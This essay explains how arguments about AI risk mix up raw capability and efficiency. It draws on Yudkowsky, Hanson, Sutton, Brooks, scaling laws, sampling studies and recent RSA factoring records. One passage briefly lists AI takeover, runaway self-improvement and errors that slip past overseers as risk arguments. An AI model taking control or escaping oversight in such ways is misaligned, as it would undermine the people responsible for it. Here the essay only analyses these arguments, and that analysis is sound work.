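# Efficiency versus raw capability in arguments about AI risk

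## What is the difference between how much a system can achieve and how efficiently it does so?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from the premise that some future system will be very capable, but "capable" can refer to either raw capability or efficiency. Raw capability is how much a system achieves with all the resources it has. Efficiency is how much it achieves per unit of resource. An old steam locomotive pulls a far heavier load than an electric scooter but wastes most of the energy in its coal. Similarly, one computer program can beat another because it uses a better method or because it runs on ten thousand times as many processors.

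The resources include compute, data, energy, time and money. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers use training compute to make a model and inference compute each time they run it. Data is the experience a system learns from, such as text, images or recorded games. Money can buy most of the other resources but not all of them. For example, it cannot buy medical records for years that have not happened yet. A system can use one resource efficiently and another wastefully, so calling it efficient means little without naming the resource. A program that learned from much of the internet's text and now runs on a phone has used an enormous amount of data but needs very little inference compute.

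Early writing on AI risk used both quantities, often under the single word "intelligence" and sometimes within the same essay.

### Counting optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure how much a system achieves. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats a mind, or anything that behaves like one, as a process that steers events towards outcomes it prefers. The better the outcome it reaches, by its own preferences, the fewer possible outcomes are at least as good.

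The calculation goes as follows. Take all the outcomes that are possible in some situation and rank them by the system's own preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Take the reciprocal of that chance, then its logarithm to base two:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

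Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes. A system that achieves the best one has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. A system that achieves the fourth best has exerted 8 bits, because only four of the 1,024 outcomes, or one in 256, are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so 20 bits means achieving an outcome in about the top millionth. The outcomes are ranked by the system's own preferences, so a high score doesn't indicate that the result is good for anyone else.

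The formula is hard to apply. An observer has to know the system's preferences or infer them from its behaviour, and someone has to decide how to weight outcomes that do not come in countable units. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

The formula doesn't account for the effort needed to reach a result. A commenter on another post in the series, Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), illustrated this with two tasks. In the first, a program must print ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. This task is much harder but scores lower, because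 vastly more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the short program. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher that tries sequences at random and learns only whether each one passes. That seems right, and it means that the score measures how rare a result is, regardless of the work needed to produce it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) pointed out that if nobody counts the time or resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. It always finds the top outcome eventually, so no other algorithm can outscore it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a related question by asking how optimization power differs from being rich, since wealth and power also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand.

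### Dividing by the resources spent

Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for efficiency. *Optimization* recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed rating a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that these are resources a system uses, not results it achieves. He borrowed the objection from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that lines of code are something programmers use up rather than something they produce. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used: "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization." By this measure, natural selection doesn't count as more intelligent than an engineer, because it took billions of years of trial and error.

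Suppose two programs design a radio antenna, choosing among many trillions of possible shapes, and each test of a shape uses the same amount of compute. The guided program tests 1,000 shapes, using each result to choose the next, and finds one that only one in a million possible shapes would equal or beat. The random program tests shapes at random and keeps the best, but it has enough compute for a billion tests. It typically finds a shape that only about one in a billion would equal or beat.

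| Program | Tests | Result | Bits per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 1,000 | 20 bits | 20 |
| Random | 1,000,000,000 | 30 bits | 0.00003 |

The random program is more than 600,000 times less efficient with compute, but it produces the better antenna. With only 1,000 tests, it would reach about 10 bits and produce a much worse antenna than the guided program. Someone who wants the best antenna available should therefore choose the random program's design, even though the guided program is the better candidate for a larger compute budget.

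How efficient a system looks may depend on which resource is counted. *Optimization* mentions a second way to rate a system, by how much thought had to go into designing it before it could get the same result from equal or fewer resources. The random program took perhaps ten minutes to write, so blind search can look efficient per hour of programmers' time.

### Whether division is the right operation

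Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply "dividing by the resources used" "makes little sense". Economists describe a factory with a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs, such as workers, machines and steel. Hanson wanted to describe minds the same way, with output on a particular task as a function of the system's inputs and features. One could then ask how fast output rises as each input rises. He did not claim this would be easy, since someone would still have to group unlike tasks and unlike inputs, and decide which inputs or features should be called "intelligence".

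The random antenna program shows how measuring intelligence by a single ratio can mislead. The program reaches about 10 bits with a thousand tests, 20 with a million and 30 with a billion, so its bits per thousand tests fall from 10 to 0.02 to 0.00003. By this measure, the program becomes about 300,000 times less intelligent just by running longer, even though its method is the same. Any such ratio depends partly on the budget. A production function keeps the whole curve, so it shows both capability and efficiency. The height of the curve at the actual budget is the system's raw capability, and the slope there is how much the next unit of compute would add.

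Another reader pointed out that giving a man more money than he can usefully spend does not make him stupider. Somebody replied that the divisor should be the resources the task required, not the resources the man owned. That resolves the rich man's case but not the falling curve, because the random program did use its billion tests.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely backed away from dividing optimization by total resources. The post calls this division "handwaving", a way to remind people that resources count, and gives a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion floating-point operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so their ratios are equal. Yudkowsky suspected that the 80-bit mind was better designed, and arithmetic strongly supports this. If each guess took one operation, blind guessing would reach about 40 bits with a trillion operations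 and about 41 with two trillion. The 40-bit mind therefore does no better than such guessing, while reaching 80 bits by guessing would take around a trillion trillion operations.

The post then criticizes Hanson's proposal. The rate at which output rises with an input is also a division, of a small change in output by a small change in resource, and Yudkowsky asks whether that is much less naive. Output is also hard to measure in common units. Economists add up unlike things by their market prices, which relies on traders to value them. But new hypotheses and drug designs do not come in interchangeable units as steel does, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Inputs raise the same difficulty. If a system treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, an outsider cannot tell whether memory is really worth that much or whether the system uses its processors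 badly.

Yudkowsky kept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs may get no ranking. Hanson seems to have the better argument about the form of the measure, though Yudkowsky's worry about units applies to a production function as much as to a ratio. The partial ordering omits a case that matters for judging danger. It ranks the two antenna programs at a thousand tests each, but leaves open what happens when the worse program has a million times the budget. One commenter on the post came close to this point, noting that the scores two minds achieve with different resources don't show how either would do with the other's. The commenter therefore suggested that the ability to use more resources should perhaps be part of the measure.

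Another objection, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, was that "intelligence" in ordinary English means power, not efficiency. If a supercomputer thought at the level of a third-grader, and a phone using a thousandth of the resources thought at the level of a second-grader, the commenter argued, people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. They probably would, but ordinary usage also takes some account of resources. Intelligence tests give everyone the same time and forbid calculators, which holds resources roughly equal. Yudkowsky's position allowed for both quantities, since anyone who wanted to discuss raw impact could refer to optimization power directly. The choice of definition matters little, provided a writer uses it consistently.

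The most radical objection came from a reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* who wanted to define "resource" first. On this reader's definition, a resource can serve several goals, and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. Efficiency then matters only for intermediate goals. Saving fuel on the way to work makes sense because the fuel has other uses. When an agent pursues its final goal, or everything it ultimately wants taken together, its resources have no other uses, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently it pursued that goal.

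This is hard to fault from the agent's own standpoint, but an outsider has a separate reason to care about efficiency, because it helps predict how much a system will achieve. A system with limited resources gets further if it wastes less at each step, so someone who knows its resources and how well it turns them into results can estimate what it will accomplish. Efficiency is therefore one of the things that determine raw capability, though large enough resources can sometimes make up for inefficiency.

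### Both quantities in the writing on risk

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Anna Salamon, appeared in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to its preferences. "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could find the few strong moves among many possible ones, but it could do this only in chess.

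The other chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), leaves out efficiency. It avoids the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty, modesty and other pleasant traits that a machine need not have. It uses the term "machine superoptimizer" instead, for a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. This description doesn't limit the resources the machine may use. A machine with access to a country's entire electricity supply could use all of it on each decision and still be a superoptimizer.

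The omission suits the chapter's purpose. The chapter imagines a genie that will enforce any moral theory to the letter throughout the universe, and considers which theory anyone would dare to give it. This thought experiment needs only the genie's power and literal-mindedness, so the resources it uses don't matter. The footnotes do address resource use. One calls the optimization notion of intelligence "incomplete" and refers readers to the chapter with Salamon. Another criticizes a formal definition by the AI researcher Shane Legg, partly because Legg's model of an agent leaves out the physical limits on the agent's own computation and the resources that computation uses.

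Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the word "efficiency" without measuring resource use. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. He writes that "intelligence" carries too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term, and he treats "superefficient algorithm" as a synonym for superintelligence. Yet he tests whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, and he defines a superhuman AI as one that outdoes the best human at all or almost all tasks, without specifying the resources it needs to do so.

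The mismatch is clearest where Armstrong discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that no computer can run. He describes some computable designs as approximating AIXI's "efficiency", but he evidently means effectiveness, since AIXI would need unlimited computing power and is therefore about as inefficient as an agent can be. However, his explanation of the term does mention limited knowledge and resources, and he goes on to argue that capable agents with almost any goal could exist in the physical world, where computing power is limited.

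Yudkowsky had made the same shift in 2008. A few lines after defining intelligence as efficient optimization, *Optimization* calls the concept of a "powerful optimization process" both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's actions kill everyone, it doesn't matter whether the machine was "really intelligent". An AI with only a weak ability to steer the future can do neither much harm nor much good. Neither claim depends on how efficiently the AI uses its resources.

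Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addressed a different danger, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which progress is rapid and feeds on itself because AI improves AI. The paper restates his old definition but warns that he invented it for other purposes and that it might not suit this one, because the narrowness of the target a search hits does not correspond closely to most of what we can observe in the historical record. The paper instead uses returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking an AI gains when it puts its work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. This measures output as a function of inputs, which is close to what Hanson had asked for.

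In the same pages, he also writes that if something can build a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy), it hardly matters whether people call it intelligent. So he still identifies the systems that worry him by their total power, while how quickly such a system might arrive depends on the return on each round of investment. Evidence for one of these premises need not be evidence for the other. Doubling the size of a data centre makes a company's AI more powerful but no more efficient, whereas a better algorithm on a small computer may get more out of each operation while the system's total power stays modest.

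People have argued that AI systems could take control from humanity, improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, and make mistakes that their overseers fail to catch, and that legal limits on compute could restrain these systems. Does each argument assume that a system achieves a great deal, or that it achieves a great deal with few resources?

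## How much can extra resources buy an inefficient system?

The random antenna program beat the guided one by running a million times as many tests. Whether a wasteful system can usually catch up this way depends on how many resources each additional bit requires, which varies enormously between kinds of problems.

### The price of a bit

Blind sampling requires doubling the number of samples for each further bit. If n outcomes are picked at random from all the possible ones, the picks scatter evenly over the ranking from best to worst. The best pick therefore typically lands in about the top 1/n, which is worth about log₂ n bits. That is why the random antenna program got about 10 bits from a thousand tests and 20 from a million.

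By the same rule, extra tries can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose an engineer's first sketch is as good as the best of a million random ones. A blind searcher needs about a million tries to match it. If a computer can run each try in a millisecond, the search takes 17 minutes, so the engineer's skill saves little time. If each try takes an hour in a laboratory, the search takes 114 years. At a billion tries a second, a blind searcher could make up a 60-bit disadvantage (2^60 tries) in about 37 years, but a 100-bit disadvantage (2^100 tries) would take 40 trillion years.

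A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished a mind's power, meaning its observable effect on the world, from its effort, which is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources used in each round. A blind searcher's power after n rounds is log₂ n, but for any other searcher the relationship between effort and power depends on the structure of the problem.

### Partial credit

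Suppose a machine has ten parts, and only one in 1,024 possible versions of each part works. A working machine is then a 100-bit target. A searcher who can test each part alone needs about 1,024 tries per part, or 10,240 in total. A searcher who learns only whether the whole machine runs has to get all ten parts right at once, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. There are also cases in between, where parts give a result only in groups:

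| Smallest group the searcher can test | Tries needed for all ten parts |
|---|---|
| One part | 10,240 |
| Two parts | 5.2 million |
| Five parts | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| All ten parts | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The rows use the same target and method of guessing, and differ only in how soon the searcher finds out that a part is right. If it gets credit for each correct part, the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to the number of parts, but without that credit each new part multiplies the number of guesses by 1,024. An inefficient system with large resources can therefore build very elaborate things if it is rewarded for partial progress.

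Giving partial credit for progress on one part of a problem saves no time if that progress undoes another part. A review essay in the journal *Inference* describes a breeder who selects cattle for milk first and for meat afterwards. If selecting for milk has reduced the meat, the breeder has to wait for new mutations to restore it, which takes roughly as long as waiting for one animal with both traits would have.

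### Natural selection

Natural selection is the largest known example of brute force. It has no foresight, but it has operated for billions of years on enormous populations. Yudkowsky set out the arithmetic in a 2007 essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*.

Let s be a gene's advantage, so that carriers have on average (1 + s) times as many children as non-carriers, and let N be the size of the population. If the gene spreads at all, then:

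generations until every member carries it = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

A 3% advantage is large for a mutation. In a population of 100,000, a gene with that advantage takes 768 generations to become universal. A gene with a 1% advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763. Freethought Blogs' *Evolution 14 How a Single Mutation Spreads Everywhere* (2007) quotes a textbook figure of 2,900 for the same case, which is what the formula gives if N counts gene copies, two per animal, instead of animals. The blog presents this as very fast, which is true in geological time, while Yudkowsky presents much the same number as absurdly slow, which is true compared with how fast an engineer works.

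Most useful mutations disappear before they spread, because the first few carriers die or happen to have no children. A mutation with fitness advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, or 6% for a 3% advantage. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a later discussion of the essay, notes that this approximation holds only for small advantages in large populations. The fuller formula gives a similar figure here, 5.8%.

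These formulas also show how much a larger population helps. In Yudkowsky's example, copying errors hit any particular letter of the genome once in 100 million copies, so a population of a million produces a given mutation about once every hundred generations. Each new mutation has a 6% chance of surviving to spread, so a successful one takes about 1,700 generations to arrive and then about 900 to spread. A population of 100 million produces the mutation every generation, which cuts the wait to about 17 generations but lengthens the spread to about 1,200. A hundred times as many animals therefore cut the total only by about half, from 2,600 generations to 1,250. The extra animals produce mutations in parallel, which shortens the wait, but they can't speed up the spread, because each generation has to follow the last.

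Evolution is even slower when genes depend on each other. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, B's chance is 10%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common, so an adaptation with many interdependent genes can take millions of years. Unrelated genes can spread at the same time. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can make a part that is useless today because another part will need it tomorrow.

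Natural selection is extremely inefficient, but it produced eyes, immune systems and human programmers. This is strong evidence that such a process can achieve far more than any blind search if it has enough time and small improvements are rewarded along the way. The evidence is weaker for results that need many parts in place at once. According to Yudkowsky, biologists know of only three cases of evolution producing a freely rotating wheel.

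### Asking a language model ten thousand times

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so researchers can easily measure how much repeated attempts help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and recorded the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On programming-contest problems, Google's tiny Gemma-2B model went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

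Those models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve has lasted better. On many of the tasks, coverage rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as log₂ n would suggest. This is a little puzzling, because repetition should work much faster than that on any one problem. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow overall curve to the mix of problems. The model's chance per attempt is one in a hundred on some problems in a test set and one in a hundred thousand on others, so each tenfold increase in attempts solves only the next hardest batch.

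Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the 10,000 answers is right. This is a minor worry for software bugs, because a program can run the tests on every proposed fix. Math word problems have no such test. On one set of them, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose an answer automatically, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. The largest gain in success rate over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the extra attempts added almost no usable answers.

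Suppose a system samples many answers, of which one in a thousand is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are then right, and more sampling doesn't change that percentage. A flawed check can even do harm when a system searches hard for answers that exploit it. Sampling therefore works well where checking is easy and reliable, as with a computer-checked proof or a program that has thorough tests, and poorly for a business strategy or a drug that needs a five-year trial.

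Training can reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more efficient at inference and added little to what they could solve with a large budget. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed that this is generally true. They trained a model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original model failed at every attempt.

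### Ord's scaling paradox

Training compute has a similar exchange rate. The scaling laws that encouraged companies to build larger models show very poor returns on extra compute, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Yet AI improved at a remarkable pace as companies scaled up their models, and many people took this as proof that scaling works extremely well.

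A scaling law relates the resources used in training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In the best-known early version, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). Charts of this relationship look encouraging because their horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

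Progress was steady despite diminishing returns because spending grew exponentially, and when returns are logarithmic, exponential spending produces linear gains. A small fall in loss can also make a large practical difference, for instance if it takes a model from usually failing at a long task to usually finishing it, so loss is a poor measure for either side to rely on. The scaling law does establish that steady gains from spending alone require a budget that keeps multiplying. If the budget stays large but stops growing, gains become very slow unless something else improves.

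### Does computational complexity keep AI weak?

Some writers go further and argue that AI cannot gain a dramatic lead because the computation required rises too steeply. They draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. With every known method that guarantees the exact answer, the work can grow explosively as the list gets longer.

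Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used this reasoning against the idea that an AI could redesign itself into something godlike almost overnight. He noted that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating chemistry is still hard. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, but its successor would be only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of two), or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued more loosely that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers and that intelligence is a huge collection of tasks of differing difficulty, so people who push forward the boundary of hard problems will never run out of work.

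The independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes both men in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and rebuilds the argument as a chain:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to the hard classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Slightly larger cases bring only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long run.

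It follows that each AI matters little and, in Gwern's version of the argument, that all AIs together do too. Gwern thinks the argument is valid but rejects its premises.

Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but real agents can accept approximate answers and often face easier cases. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, researchers had by 2007 found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They have also solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, because practical cases are often much easier than the worst one. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow white lines on the floor.

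Against the claim that the best agent leads only slightly, Gwern argues that complexity theory leaves out constant factors by design, such as hardware speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same growth curve even if one is thousands of times faster. An agent can also acquire more computers, but Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, which seems to be the central weakness of the 70% figure. As Gwern notes, the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent mind. It could also work for longer. At two units of work a year, a design that needs four units takes two years. Under Naam's own assumption, then, progress takes steadily more work, but each generation need not be worse than the last.

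Gwern points out that a slight edge can win a whole prize, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, and Gwern doubts that the difference in behaviour is anything like proportional, yet humans control the planet. No one can measure whether humans are 113 times as intelligent as cats, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, but it does show that poor returns per neuron can accompany an overwhelming advantage.

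Small advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program of 2016. These ratings give Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%, though strong players often draw. Software is also easy to copy. Millions of minds at an ordinary human level would change the world even if they solved no larger instances of hard problems than people do now.

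Myhrvold's examples have aged badly. He named chess and Go as the most impressive successes of AI, but Gwern observes that both are hard in exactly the sense that was supposed to keep mathematics out of AI's reach. AI has since succeeded in mathematics too. Eisele (2026) recounts in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in November 2026 a research version of Anthropic's model Claude proved that VP and VNP, two classes in algebraic complexity theory, are different.

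The essay includes a fable about two roundworms who debate whether larger creatures could ever matter. The optimist concedes that a bigger animal may be less efficient cell for cell, but says this doesn't matter as long as the extra neurons still bring positive returns. This is slightly too generous, because the returns must also outweigh the food the extra neurons need. Whether they do is an empirical question that complexity theory cannot settle. Gwern concludes something similar, that establishing a useful limit on AI would require tracing the whole path from resources to performance on many tasks, and from there to economic or military results.

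### A worked example: breaking RSA numbers

Gwern's reply about approximate answers doesn't apply to problems that need an exact answer, such as factoring. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into the two primes that someone multiplied to make it, and a number close to one of those primes is useless. A proposed factor is easy to check, though, because a computer can do it with one division. When Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, broke the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260 in September 2026, he just posted 130 digits with the words "divides RSA-260", as reported in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

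The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic raised it to 896 bits using Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis published the two prime factors, each 135 digits long, in *RSA-896* (2026).

The best known method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. It gets round the lack of partial credit by collecting a vast number of small arithmetic relations, each of which a computer can check alone, and then combining them in one large matrix calculation. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, give its running time, which grows more slowly than any exponential and faster than any polynomial. For a number N, leaving out a correction term that shrinks as N grows, it is:

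work ≈ exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ]

| | 829 bits (2020) | 896 bits (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ln N | 574.6 | 621.1 |
| ln ln N | 6.354 | 6.431 |
| Whole exponent | 54.84 | 56.74 |

The exponents differ by 1.90, so the newer record took about e^1.90, or 6.7, times as much work. With the cruder method of trying every possible divisor in turn, the same 67 extra bits would have multiplied the work by about 12 billion. These records are possible mostly because of the sieve, which mathematicians developed decades ago.

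Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the older record took roughly 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), with 2,450 spent collecting relations and 250 on the matrix. The same software on the same processors would therefore have needed about 18,000 core-years for the 896-bit number. Eisele puts the actual run at about 30 GPU-years over ten days, which implies some 1,100 GPUs working at once. Each GPU did the work of about 600 of the 2020 cores, or nearly 40 of their sixteen-core chips.

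That factor of 600 combines hardware and code, and the published figures do not separate the two. None of it came from a new mathematical method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, attributes the records to versions of the sieve that run on GPUs and calls this faster engineering. The GPUs supplied the raw speed, but they needed software that could run on them, which Claude adapted from existing software. Powerful GPUs were already on sale in 2020, so some of the gain had probably been available for years to anyone willing to do the programming. Bigger machines therefore explain only part of the record, and cheaper programming labour explains a good deal of it.

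The formula also shows the limits of extra hardware. A 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. If the software scaled well, a company with 10,000 GPUs could finish in about a month. For the 2,048-bit keys in common use, *Is RSA broken?* estimates about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years. No plausible data centre could complete a meaningful fraction of that. In November 2026, AI-written papers from Google proved the sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions previously needed. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that people took them as a sign that RSA had been broken, although the papers contain no faster method.

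A better method would require far less extra work. Gutmann and Neuhaus say the work for Shor's algorithm grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 896 to 2,048 bits would multiply it by about five. The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

But an attacker may not have to factor anything. Gwern uses the methods of the US National Security Agency to illustrate how agents get round hard problems. The agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and stolen keys. An ordinary computer with a stolen key can read the messages almost at once, whether the key has 896 bits or 2,048.

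## What does "The Bitter Lesson" show about efficiency?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that can use more computation. His reason is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them will stay the same. If it did, building in human knowledge of the task would be about the only way to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available to any method that can use it. Sutton's claim is narrower than the lesson readers often take from this influential essay, that bigger machines beat cleverer methods. In factoring, for example, a better method would save far more work than any plausible number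 of extra GPUs.

Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had spent years on programs that captured human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a simpler program with special hardware and very deep search beat Kasparov in 1997. They objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judges that this effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to predict who will win from a given position, was also important in Go.

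In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Deep learning later relied on even less human knowledge and even more compute, along with huge training sets. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks use none of these and have only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

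According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from someone who scales up search or learning. But being general is not enough. The random antenna program is as general as a method can be and can use any amount of compute, yet its results improve very slowly. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily, but blind search is also search, so we can't predict which programs will do well just from knowing that they use search.

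### Level and slope

A method's efficiency with today's compute is separate from how quickly its results improve as compute grows. Suppose judges score two translation programs out of 100. A program built from handwritten grammar rules scores 60 with today's compute and gains 2 points each time its compute grows tenfold. A general learning program scores 36 but gains 10 points for the same increase.

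| Compute (today = 1) | Handcrafted program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 10 | 62 | 46 |
| 100 | 64 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 76 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 86 |

The curves cross at 1,000 times today's budget, which would take about 20 years to reach if compute doubled every two years. Budgets for notable AI models have grown much faster than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 times a year, and at that rate the curves would cross in about five years. At the slower rate, a researcher with a three-year grant should still choose the handcrafted program, which would lead by about 61 points to 41 when the grant ended, even though it would eventually fall behind.

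Which program is more efficient depends on the scale. To score 56, the learning program needs 10,000 times as much compute as the handcrafted one. To score 70, the handcrafted program needs about 40 times as much as the learning one. The winning method uses a large amount of compute more efficiently, but looks wasteful to people who compare the two using a small amount. So "The Bitter Lesson" does not imply that efficiency is irrelevant.

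Someone working at today's budget sees only the first row of the table. Estimating the slope requires runs at several budgets, and the slope may still change at larger ones. Sutton chose his four cases with hindsight and did not count the general methods that received more compute and stalled. His essay is good evidence that such crossings happen, but not evidence of how often they do.

### Brooks on total cost

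The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying the ingenuity, only in different places. His first example is convolution, which people designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they label the images. He adds that networks perform worse where designers have left out useful knowledge. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person makes that mistake, he writes, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

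Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest, because Sutton's essay already lists convolution among the ideas that survived. Convolution improves a program's performance without reducing how much it gains from more computation, because the network is still free to learn what any particular object looks like. A hand-written description of a stop sign also improves performance, but it may later hinder further gains. A reader of Brooks's post described the trick as building in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones, and admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

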